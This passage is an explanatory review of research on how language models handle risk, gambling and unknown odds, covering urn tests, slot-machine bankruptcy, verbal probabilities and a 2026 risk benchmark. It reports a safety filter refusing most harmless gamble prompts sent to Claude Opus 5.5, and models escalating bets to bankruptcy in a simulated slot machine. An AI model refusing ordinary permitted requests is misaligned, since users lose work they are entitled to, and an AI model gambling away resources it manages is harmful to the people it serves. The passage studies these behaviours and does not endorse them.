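Ge and colleagues point instead to mathematical training. They compared open models that share a base but were trained differently afterwards. The general assistant version of Qwen2.5 7B behaved like the other conversational models, while the version trained for mathematics followed expected value much more closely. They found the same split in other model families, and other parts of training seemed to matter little. This doesn't rule out an effect of safety training, because they measured how far choices departed from expected value, not caution itself. But it suggests that a model may start out cautious or inconsistent and become less so as it learns to calculate.

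In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios by replying with a single letter, so they couldn't calculate first. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how much returns vary. All twelve, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were risk averse.

To compare the models, the researchers gave each portfolio a score of μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. The number β measures risk aversion, and it ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Take a portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 30%:

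| | 8% return, 10% deviation | 12% return, 30% deviation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B (β = 0.0031) | 8 − 0.0031 × 164 = 7.5 | 12 − 0.0031 × 1,044 = 8.8 | Riskier |
| Ministral 3 8B (β = 0.0114) | 8 − 0.0114 × 164 = 6.1 | 12 − 0.0114 × 1,044 = 0.1 | Safer |

Both choices are reasonable, because investors differ in how much return they will give up for stability. But someone who asks for a recommendation without mentioning risk will get a different portfolio depending on the model.

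The models clearly understood the numbers, since they chose the portfolio with the higher return when it also had the lower risk. But when the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one of the letters used to label them. Adding a third, clearly worse portfolio also changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster showed each pair in both orders to cancel out the effect of position.

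Caution may be a first response that calculation often overrides. That would explain how these results fit with those of Marks and Vollberg, whose models could reason before answering. This is a guess, because the two experiments used different tasks and mostly different models. It is also unclear where the first response comes from, because all twelve models had both learned from human writing and been through post-training.

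### Models that gamble too much

The strongest evidence that models are not generally cautious comes from a simulated slot machine. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 and let them play until they stopped or ran out of money. The machine paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so it returned an average of 90 cents per dollar bet. A model given these odds should have stopped at once.

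When every bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games. When they could bet any amount from $5 to $100, the rate ranged from 5% to 72% and was highest for Llama 3.1 8B. After a loss, models that could choose their bet increased the share of their remaining money that they bet by an average of 58%. With fixed bets, that share rises by about 10% because the same $10 comes out of a smaller balance.

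Larger bets alone would cause more bankruptcies, so Lee and colleagues ran another test with Llama 3.1 8B and a maximum bet of $70:

| Rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% |
| The model picks one bet and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks a new bet each round | 85% |
| The same, with a maximum of the whole balance | 80% |

Most of the harm came from being able to change the bet after each result. The model usually stopped at its first loss when the bet was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the bet. In a similar comparison, Llama and another small model often refused to play when the bet was fixed, so part of the difference comes from whether they started playing.

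Having a goal also made the models take more risks. In a second game, every gamble lost money on average, and the safest and riskiest had the same expected loss. Asking a model to set its own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36% and led it to choose the riskiest gamble more often. Many models then raised their target during play. Telling them to maximise their reward had no such effect.

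Not all of the slot machine results are errors, because only half of the prompts included the chance of winning, and some hinted at hidden patterns. The models were also mostly small and are now old. But the experiments show that caution in a single choice doesn't guarantee caution in a series of choices.

GPT-4o mini's willingness to take risks varied from test to test. It was risk averse when Buchanan and Foster asked it to choose a portfolio, but it took more than half of the losing gambles that Marks and Vollberg offered. On the slot machine with maximum bets of $30 to $70, it went bankrupt in at most 5% of games when it had to bet the maximum, and in 15% to 18% when it could choose its bets.

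## Do chatbots avoid options whose odds are unknown?

In urn tests, most of the chatbots tested chose the urn with known odds almost every time. Some did so even though they follow expected value closely in ordinary gambles. But the two urns were equally good bets, so the results don't show that a model would accept a worse bet to avoid unknown odds. The models tested were also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

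### Choosing between two urns

In 2024, Bini, Cong and colleagues gave twelve models the two-urn version of Ellsberg's test, 100 times each, for *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026). One urn held equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other held an unknown mix. The models chose an urn for a $20 bet on red, then for a $20 bet on black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, the most advanced large models in the study, picked the evenly split urn for both colours every time. GPT-4 had been less consistent in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, where it preferred unknown odds in a story about fruit.

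Asking about both colours rules out the explanation that the models chose the known urn because they guessed the unknown one held fewer balls of the winning colour. The order of the options is also an unlikely explanation. The published prompt lists the known urn first both times, but when Bini and colleagues listed a 50% chance of $1,000 first and a sure $500 second, the same four models took the sure $500 in every run.

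People were less uniform in the experiment by Sozzo and others, where 79% of participants picked the known urn both times. However, 100 replies from one model are more like 100 answers from one person than answers from 100 people. Four people drawn at random from that experiment would all have preferred the known urn about 39% of the time (0.79⁴), so agreement among four models is weak evidence that models are more ambiguity averse than people.

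Bini and colleagues also found that larger and newer models gave more humanlike answers to questions about preferences in general. They suggest that training on human feedback is partly responsible, but they did not test this.

### Known odds, unknown odds and reasoning

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested mostly small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families by having them choose between two urns. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball from either urn paid the same prize, such as $30. The researchers varied the prize, the wording and the order of the urns. Most models picked the urn with the known ratio nearly every time, whatever the prize.

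Some of the same models handled known odds very differently. In another test, the researchers had models choose between a sure amount from $10 to $100 and a gamble worth 5% to 15% more or less on average. With reasoning on, Qwen3 4B, the model they studied most closely, switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble was worth more, and it showed little loss aversion. Models that answered without reasoning tended to gamble about equally often whatever the gamble was worth. Reasoning also made choices more consistent in other ways. For example, a model that preferred A to B and B to C was more likely to prefer A to C.

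So reasoning brought choices into line with expected value but did not remove the preference for the known urn. This may be because the two bets have the same expected value if the models assume a 50% chance of red in the unknown urn, which is the natural estimate without any information about it. Marks and Vollberg found that several chatbots rarely prefer a sure option unless it has the same expected value as the gamble, and choosing the known urn may likewise be a way of breaking a tie. Neither urn experiment let the models answer that the bets were equally good.

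The test by Kuzmics and colleagues, in which the known bet wins only 49% of the time, would show whether a model picks known odds just to break a tie. Lowering the known chance to 45% or 40% would show how much chance of winning a model will give up for known odds.

Tak and colleagues also paid only for red balls, so a model might have suspected that the unknown urn held few of them. Such suspicion is unlikely to be the main reason people avoid unknown urns. The psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth, quoted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), observed in 1985 that most people don't mind which colour they bet on in an urn with unknown contents, which suggests that they give each colour a 50% chance. Researchers would have to ask a chatbot to bet on black too before assuming that it does the same.

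A control condition would also help. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) analyses an experiment in which people divide money among three possible outcomes, with the same odds as the colours in Ellsberg's 90-ball urn. In a second version, the experimenters announce that all three probabilities are one third, so any difference in how people divide the money should come from the ambiguity. Researchers could similarly tell chatbots in some prompts that the second urn is half red. If a model still favoured the first urn in those prompts, something other than unknown odds would be responsible.

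### A model that only looked neutral

One model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, seemed at first to have no preference between the urns. On closer inspection, Tak and colleagues found that it was largely following the order in which the options appeared. Because they had shuffled the order, this habit produced the same average as indifference. The table shows how three imaginary models would score:

| | Picks known urn when it comes first | Picks known urn when it comes second | Average |
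|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers known odds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Has no preference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Researchers therefore need to shuffle the options and also compare the results for each order. If the urn with known odds had always come first, a model that always picked the first option would have looked completely ambiguity averse.

Even consistent answers from small models may not reflect a considered preference. Qwen3 4B's minimum selling price for household items such as a mug averaged $5.17, but its maximum buying price for the same items averaged $7.89. People usually ask for more than they would pay. The model's answers also set a smaller bonus for a longer wait, which makes little sense.

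Telling the models to act out an emotion changed some of their choices. Research on people links sadness to weaker ambiguity aversion, but telling Qwen3 4B to act sad slightly strengthened its preference for the urn with known odds. When the researchers instead added a pattern associated with sadness to the model's internal activity, the preference weakened, especially for larger prizes. Qwen3 8B responded erratically. When offered ordinary gambles, Qwen3 4B took almost none if told to act afraid and took more losing ones if told to act angry. The prompts asked for an emotion, so these results don't show that a user's worried tone would have the same effect.

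It is much less clear how the leading models of late 2026 would answer the urn questions. Marks and Vollberg tested newer chatbots such as GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, but told them the odds of every gamble. Good results on such gambles are weak evidence of how a model handles unknown odds, because Qwen3 4B followed expected value when told the odds but strongly preferred the known urn in the urn questions.

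### Odds given in words

Einhorn and Hogarth complained that urns "obscure the fact that most real-world generating processes are not precisely known". An adviser may know that a supplier is likely to deliver on time without knowing the exact probability. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, tested how models handle descriptions such as "likely".

Researchers offered each model a choice between a stated chance of winning $100, from 5% to 95%, and a chance described only by a phrase such as "likely". For each phrase, they estimated the stated chance at which the model would pick each option half the time. The table compares these switching points with the percentages that people in an earlier study associated with the phrases.

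| Phrase | People's reading | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 95% | 71% | 61% |
| Likely | 80% | 65% | 50% | 46% |
| Probable | 70% | 55% | 48% | 33% |
| Possible | 60% | 55% | 4% | 4% |
| Unlikely | 25% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The lowest stated chance was 5%, so a figure below 5% means the model took even that chance in most of its replies. GPT-5 Mini would usually take a stated 55% chance of $100 over a "likely" one. If "likely" meant 80%, as people tend to read it, that choice would give up $25 on average.

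Wang, Lin and colleagues interpret the switching point as the probability the model attaches to the phrase. But a model that reads "likely" as 80% and dislikes vague odds could also switch at 50%. Asking the model what percentage it understands by "likely" would help separate its reading of the word from its dislike of vague odds. A low reading seems plausible for "possible", because an event with a 1% chance is still possible. The models also did not discount "almost certain", although it leaves little room for doubt about the odds.

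Some of the smaller models' answers fit neither explanation. Qwen2.5 7B switched at 5% for "likely" and at 36% for "uncertain", as if an uncertain win were better than a likely one. The instructions may also have affected the results. The open models had to answer at once, and the researchers told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values, a restriction that chatbots don't have in ordinary use.

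In another test, the researchers replaced the percentages in a set of lotteries with phrases, chosen partly to match each model's own switching points. The choices of five open models still changed. For Qwen2.5 32B, the estimate of loss aversion, λ, rose from 1.2 with percentages to 2.0 when phrases described the riskier option. That estimate is unreliable because the fitted formula predicted the model's choices less accurately than the researchers' own standard requires. Some of the phrases were also poor substitutes for the percentages. For this model, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%, but they corresponded to about 32% and 68% after the researchers scaled its switching points to add up to 100%, so the model was partly responding to a different gamble.

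### Why some urn experiments can't measure ambiguity aversion

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose between insurance claims that might need investigation, and between urn gambles with three degrees of ambiguity. The models first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble, then chose among two to four of them at a time. Although the study used ambiguous bets, it did not measure the models' attitudes to ambiguity.

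Helzner estimated how closely the models' choices followed expected utility, the average satisfaction a model should expect from each option given its own beliefs. A score of zero means random choice, and a higher score means the model more reliably picks the option with the highest expected utility. On the urn gambles, GPT-4o's score fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear trend, but on the insurance task the experiment was too imprecise to detect even an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

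Helzner points out that this method cannot test for ambiguity aversion, because it has to infer the model's beliefs from the same choices it scores. If a model always avoids urns with unknown contents, its choices can be fitted by assuming it expects those urns to hold few winning balls, and it can still get a high score. If no set of beliefs fits the choices, the method treats the mismatch as randomness. A proper test would need a separate measure of ambiguity attitude, such as how much weight the model gives to the worst possible odds.

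### Preferring to do nothing

A chatbot may also advise against a plan because it favours inaction, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested for it with realistic dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and their omission bias was stronger than people's.

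In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same bias. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could change the advice. For example, such a model might advise against reporting a colleague if asked "Should I report this?" but against keeping quiet if asked "Should I stay silent?". According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases also appeared in more naturalistic dilemmas, where people showed neither.

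Omission bias and ambiguity aversion often lead to the same advice. A company that stays out of a new market avoids both taking action and facing unknown odds. But the two conflict when inaction is the option with unknown odds. A patient may have good statistics on the results of an operation but none on how the disease will develop without it. Ambiguity aversion then favours the operation, while omission bias favours waiting. Cheung and colleagues tested moral choices, so their experiments don't establish whether chatbots favour inaction as strongly in medicine or business.

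### How overconfidence and ambiguity aversion could coexist

The psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky proposed the competence hypothesis in *Preference and Belief* (1991): people avoid unknown odds in subjects where they feel ignorant but accept them where they feel knowledgeable. This offers a way to explain why an overconfident chatbot, which should trust its own estimates of unknown odds, might still avoid them.

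In one of Heath and Tversky's experiments, people answered questions, stated their confidence in each answer, and then chose between betting on the answer and entering a lottery whose chance of winning matched that confidence. They tended to bet on their answers when they felt they knew the subject, and to choose the lottery when they did not. People who knew a lot about politics but little about football preferred betting on politics to the lottery, and the lottery to betting on football. Heath and Tversky suggested that people choose this way because an expert who wins can take credit, while someone who loses a bet on an unfamiliar subject looks foolish.

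If chatbots behaved similarly, they could avoid an urn with unknown contents and still rely too much on their own forecasts. Suppose a model is 90% confident in a forecast that has a 60% chance of being right. If it could bet on either that forecast or a lottery with an 80% chance of winning, for the same prize, it would choose the forecast and lower its chance of winning from 80% to 60%. The same model might always choose an urn with known contents over one with unknown contents, because nobody can be an expert on an urn whose contents are hidden.

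For the same reason, urn experiments can't test the hypothesis. Researchers could instead repeat Heath and Tversky's procedure by asking a chatbot how confident it is in each of many answers, then having it choose between betting on the answer and taking a lottery whose chance of winning equals that confidence. A model that avoids all unknown odds would always take the lottery. One that fits the competence hypothesis would bet on its answers in subjects where it seems competent and take the lottery in the others.

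The programming jobs that Barkan and colleagues offered were also bets on a model's own ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer of them than its forecasts justified, which suggests that a model that states high confidence is not always willing to bet on itself. But the alternative was to decline and earn nothing, not to enter a lottery with the same odds, so its reluctance could have been ordinary risk aversion.

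## Have the newest models stopped playing safe?

In simple gambles with known odds, most of the newest models tested have almost stopped playing safe. When offered a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which is worth 10 on average, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would usually take a sure 8 instead. GPT-5.6 Sol gambles even when the alternative is a sure 9. But several recent models become more cautious when the stakes rise or when they choose for a person, and Claude Opus 5 often takes the safe option in realistic situations.

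Most of this evidence comes from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, which Mikaelson and colleagues published in November 2026 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation.

### Finding the switching point

The researchers find a model's switching point, or certainty equivalent, by asking it to choose between the 20-token gamble and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, repeating each choice 50 times. They present each amount in a separate question, so the model doesn't know that others will follow, and they vary which option comes first.

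A sure 10 tokens is worth the same as the gamble, so a risk-neutral model could choose either. Because the amounts are whole tokens, its switching point is about 9.5 if it takes the sure 10 and about 10.5 if it gambles, and both count as risk neutral.

GPT-4.1 switched from the gamble to the sure option at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. GPT-5.1 still accepted a sure 9 tokens in some of its replies, but GPT-5.6 almost never did. GPT-5.6 behaves like most of the chatbots that Marks and Vollberg tested, which preferred the sure option mainly when it was worth the same as the gamble.

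The researchers also checked whether irrelevant changes to the prompt affected the answers. They rewrote the prompt in 18 other tones, including legal language and the voice of a film noir narrator. They also added single sentences, for example that the user's poker group would see the answer, or that the Atlantic Ocean widens by a few centimetres a year. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed their choices. Early models were less stable, and came closer to neutral when they could reason first or saw both options together. Mikaelson and colleagues also describe Claude Opus 5 as more stable, but their results table shows the reverse.

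Models also differ in how sharply they switch, which the switching point does not show. Most of the newest models go from always gambling to always taking the sure option within one step, while Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often change over gradually. Buchanan and Foster measured this kind of difference in their portfolio experiment. Their estimates imply that when one portfolio scores two points higher than another on a model's own scale of return and risk, Gemma 4 31B picks it about 95% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 52%, which is close to chance.

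### Caution at higher stakes

A model that does well on small gambles may behave differently on large ones. Mikaelson and colleagues offered six models gambles with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, so the largest paid $5 million or $15 million. The table shows each model's risk premium, which is negative for a risk-averse model.

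| | Average payoff of $10 | Average payoff of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about −8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | about −5% | about −15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about −10% | about −24% |
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

At the highest stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 would accept a sure $7.6 million instead of a gamble worth $10 million on average. Someone who tested a model on a small investment before giving it a whole portfolio could therefore be surprised by how cautious it became.

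A person might sensibly show the same pattern. For someone with $100,000 in savings whose utility is the logarithm of total wealth, a common assumption in economics, the certainty equivalent of the $10 million gamble is √(5.1 × 15.1) − 0.1, or about $8.68 million, a premium of −13%. For the $10 gamble, the premium is practically zero. Logarithmic utility could therefore explain why caution rises with the stakes, but not why Claude Sonnet 5's premium is −10% on the $10 gamble.

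Mikaelson and colleagues do not know why the stakes matter. They suggest that models may have learned the pattern from human behaviour, since people also become more cautious when large sums of real money are involved. They also suggest that safety training might cause it, citing a study by Ouyang and colleagues. But in that study, extra safety training hardly changed the attitude to risk of GPT-4o, the most relevant model here.

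Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick may look neutral here only because they were given the gamble's expected value and asked to reason before answering. Both were far more cautious in the benchmark's anchor study, which used bare dollar gambles with average payoffs from $4 to $200. When a gamble could pay nothing, Qwen3 8B took even the lowest sure amount on offer.

The anchor study reports switching points as positions between a gamble's worst and best outcomes. The next table converts them into dollars for the other eight models.

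| | 50% chance of $8 | 50% chance of $400 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $3.80 | $190 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $3.80 | $190 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $3.70 | $185 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3.77 | $172 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $3.62 | $165 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.22 | $137 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $3.40 | $123 |
| GLM-5.2 | $2.75 | $65 |

The first two models are effectively neutral, because they switched at the first sure amount below the average payoff. GLM-5.2 is a large exception to the trend. It would accept about $65 in place of a gamble worth $200, a premium of −68%. It is also more cautious on these gambles than its predecessor, GLM-4.6, and Llama 4 Maverick is more cautious than Llama 3.3.

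### Choosing for someone else

In another set of token gambles, the researchers varied whether the tokens would go to the model itself, a person or another AI system. When the model chose for someone else, the prompt asked it to estimate what the recipient would prefer. In a further version, the researchers told the model that each of the person's tokens was worth $10. The table shows the switching points for the 20-token gamble.

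| | For itself | For a person | For a person, at $10 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

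When choosing for a person, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 2 tokens out of 10, as much as GPT-4.1 did in the basic test. This may reflect a prediction about people, who tend to be risk averse, rather than the models' own view of a good choice. GPT-5.6 did not adjust in this way, so it would give cautious and bold clients the same recommendation unless they mentioned their attitude to risk.

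Mikaelson and colleagues also count Llama 4 Maverick as more cautious when choosing for a person, but this shift need not lower the expected payoff. Its switching point moved from 10.4 to 9.6, which could result from taking the sure option instead of gambling at 10 tokens, where both options are worth the same on average.

Giving the tokens a use usually made models more cautious. The researchers told models that more tokens would bring more computing power, or would steer future answers more strongly towards helpful behaviour. Across these tests and the one with money, they found 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 of them towards the sure option. Claude Opus 5's switching point for its own tokens fell by about 1.1 when the tokens determined how strongly its answers would be steered. GPT-5.6 did not respond to any of these changes. None of the prompts involved a real payment, and the researchers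 take no position on whether a model treats such consequences as real.

### Realistic situations

The researchers also wrote 13 vignettes. Six were about decisions that affect people, such as choosing a crop during a drought or a construction method for a subway line, and the other seven were about an AI system's own situation, such as its computing power or number of users. Each offered a choice between a sure result and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. In a medical vignette, for example, one treatment extended patients' lives by a fixed number of years, while the other gave half of them 15 more years and the rest 2.

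To isolate the effect of the story, the researchers compared each answer with the model's answers to gambles of similar size and spread without a story. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, only the vignette about a teachers' pension fund made a clear difference, and it made both more cautious. Otherwise, they treated a choice between medical treatments much like a choice between amounts of money. In the token gambles, though, Gemini 3.8 Flash became more cautious when a person's money was at stake.

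Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of the 13 vignettes, with premiums below −20%. The story made it more cautious than the numbers alone did in nine of the 13, and never made it less cautious. The effect was largest in vignettes about an AI system's autonomy, reach, energy and computing power.

Some of this caution may not be risk aversion. For example, in the autonomy vignette, the model had to choose between two sets of rules for an AI system. In one version, the first set let the system make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, while the second gave equal chances of 80 or 10, an average of 45. Claude Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14, writing, "I don't think expected autonomy is the right thing to optimize here." It explained that human oversight catches errors and that a coin toss is a poor way to earn more freedom.

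Treated as a gamble, this choice implies a premium below −69%, but that calculation assumes that more autonomy is always better. A chooser who sees no benefit in extra autonomy can turn the gamble down whatever its attitude to risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 accepted the vignette's assumption and treated autonomy as something to maximise. Offered a sure 34 decisions, both calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it, which makes them look risk neutral. Claude Opus 5 looks risk averse because it did not accept the assumption.

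A clear consequence can also make caution more consistent. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote three matched pairs of vignettes in which models tended to be cautious. In one vignette of each pair, a low outcome triggered a stated event, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. In the other, the low outcome was just a smaller number. Rewording the prompts moved the switching point by 1% to 6% of the range between the worst and best outcomes when there was a stated event, and by 15% to 24% when there was not. The researchers suggest that a stated threshold gives the model one obvious rule to follow, and that without one it must decide each time whether the situation calls for restraint.

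### Why newer models follow the numbers

Mikaelson and colleagues examined models' written explanations for evidence that older models were cautious because they could not calculate expected value. They compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and collected 13,538 replies in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. Two other models then classified the reasons in each reply without being told which model had written it.

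When the older models chose against the expected value, most of them had worked it out. All but three models stated an expected value in at least 93% of such replies. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 (62%), GPT-4o (52%) and Llama 3.3 (31%). Wrong calculations accounted for at most 5% of these choices in every family except GLM, where they accounted for 11%. More often, the older models calculated correctly and then decided that something in the story mattered more.

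Newer models are more likely to choose by expected value. Among replies that chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that never discussed the story in the problem rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6, and it rose in the other six model families too. On this account, models have become more risk-neutral because they increasingly apply one rule to every problem, and they have not necessarily developed a taste for risk.

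This qualifies the finding by Ge and colleagues that mathematical training brings choices closer to expected value, because a model can calculate correctly and still choose on other grounds. The ability to calculate still matters when the answer format makes calculation difficult, which would explain why early models were more cautious when they had to answer without reasoning.

The account also depends on the models' own explanations, which may not reflect how they decided. A model can write out a calculation after settling on an answer, or leave out the consideration that determined its choice. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not know which part of training caused the change.

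The trend is also less general than the overall figures suggest. Across the seven families, the story clearly changed the answer in 65 of 131 usable tests for the older models and 43 of 141 for the newer ones. These tests include the token gambles as well as the vignettes. Splitting the families into two groups shows where the fall came from:

| Families | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
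| Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek | 39 | 3 or 4 |
| Llama, Kimi, GLM | 26 | 39 or 40 |

Context effects almost disappeared in the first group and became more common in the second. But some of these effects brought models closer to expected value. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, was cautious with dollar gambles presented without context and nearly risk-neutral when the prompt specified who was deciding and why. Its written reasoning suggests that, without this information, it guessed how cautious the decision-maker would want to be.

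### Refusals by Claude Opus 5.5

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, but left it out of their main results because so many of their requests ended in refusals. In the basic token gamble, all requests for the model to choose for itself ended in refusals, as did 69% of requests to choose for a person. In the vignettes, the refusal rate was 70% for those about AI systems and 33% for those about people. Even gambles with no story had refusal rates of up to 33%. Claude Opus 5 answered all 17,750 of the same prompts.

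The prompt's wording seems to have mattered more than the decision it described. In the autonomy vignette, the refusal rate was 1% when the prompt described the sure option first and 89% when it described the gamble first, although both versions contained the same information.

The refusals probably came from a separate safety filter. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a request returns a special refusal code if a classifier (a program that checks for prohibited content) blocks it. When the model itself declines, it replies in ordinary text. Mikaelson and colleagues describe refusal codes from a safety filter, so the refusals are weak evidence about Claude Opus 5.5's attitude to risk. They report that the refusals came with no reason, although according to Anthropic's documentation each refusal includes a policy category.

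Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists some possible triggers. One classifier flags certain requests about developing advanced language models, and it applies to Opus 5.5 but not to Opus 5. It might explain the refusals in vignettes about computing power and training data, but it seems unlikely to block a bare gamble. Another classifier blocks attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, and some of the benchmark's prompts asked for reasoning. But that classifier also applies to Opus 5, which had no refusals.

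The simplest explanation is that the filter made mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests in the company's own tests, and that Anthropic temporarily accepted a wider safety margin in its protections against cyber misuse while it worked to reduce false alarms. Whatever the cause, refusing a request is different from choosing the sure option, so these results do not show that Claude Opus 5.5 is more risk averse than its predecessor.

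### What coin-toss gambles leave out

Every gamble in the benchmark had two equally likely outcomes, which makes the results easy to compare but doesn't show how a model treats small or large probabilities. A model that treated a 1% chance as 2% but handled 50% correctly would look risk-neutral in all of these tests, yet it would pay up to 20 tokens for a 1% chance of winning 1,000, which is worth only 10. The benchmark also can't show whether a model would keep following expected value over a series of bets. Lee and colleagues found that some older models lost all their money in that setting.

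The neutral results may also depend on letting models reason before they answer. The twelve models that had to answer Buchanan and Foster's questions with a single letter were all risk averse. Most of them were not in the benchmark, but early models in the benchmark were also more cautious without reasoning. An application that asks for an instant answer may therefore get more cautious choices than these tests suggest.

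The benchmark also did not test ambiguity. Its vignettes describe the outcome as unpredictable but always give the odds as 50%, so a model that follows expected value can calculate the answer. In Ellsberg's urn, the model would first have to assign a probability to drawing a black ball, and the benchmark provides no evidence about how the newest models would do that.

Models may still differ when there is no simple calculation to make. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 100 people on three tasks: steering a drone through uncertain winds, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing in a changing market. In each task, the models and people first estimated the danger from incomplete information and then chose how cautiously to act. The researchers could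 therefore distinguish a model that gives higher estimates of danger from one that acts more cautiously at the same estimate.

Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the models had a consistent attitude to risk, because five of the six kept the same order from most to least cautious across all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. With Grok 4 included, the ranking on the drone task correlated at only 0.33 with the rankings on the other two, which is not statistically significant for six models. The tasks had no known expected value to compare choices with, so the results show which models were more cautious than others, but not whether any was too cautious.

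## Is it a mistake to prefer the safer or better-known option?

Preferring the safer option is hard to defend when the bet is small and similar bets come up often. It can be reasonable when one bet decides much of a person's wealth or health, even if the gamble is worth more on average. Economists disagree about whether avoiding unknown odds can be rational, but there is no comparable defence of overconfidence.

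### Many small bets

The main argument for maximising expected value is that luck tends to even out over many bets. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss but accept 100. A single toss earns $125 on average but loses money half the time. (Clatterbuck and colleagues put the average at $250, but 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 750 = 125.) A hundred tosses earn $12,500 on average and lose money only if heads comes up 42 times or fewer, which has a probability of about 7%. With 1,000 tosses, the probability of a loss is about three in a million.

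The tosses have to be independent, and the person has to be able to afford a run of losses. Someone with only $750 could be unable to keep playing after the first toss.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, notes that refusing one such bet while accepting many is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, a problem the economist Paul Samuelson raised in 1963. Suppose a person would refuse a single toss however much they had already won or lost. They would then refuse the hundredth toss, so they should prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning they should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

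Other theories allow both choices. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), also by Thoma, describes the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In a simple version, a person values a bet at the average of the worse result from two independent tries. One toss is then worth −$312.50, because both tries win only a quarter of the time, while 100 tosses are worth about $7,600. But the person has to consider the tosses together. A chatbot asked about each one in a separate conversation can't do that unless the user mentions the others.

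The diminishing value of money is a weak justification for caution about small sums. Song and colleagues used the utility formula x^(1−r) / (1−r), in which economists call r relative risk aversion when x is total wealth. GPT-4.1 would accept about 7.57 guaranteed tokens in place of a 50% chance of 20. A person with $10,000 would need an r of about 500 to make the same choice in dollars. That person would also refuse to risk $14 on a coin toss, however large the prize.

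### One large bet

When a bet puts much of a person's wealth at stake, turning it down can be justified even if it has the higher average payoff, solely because each extra dollar matters less the more they have. For example, losing a home usually matters more than gaining a second one.

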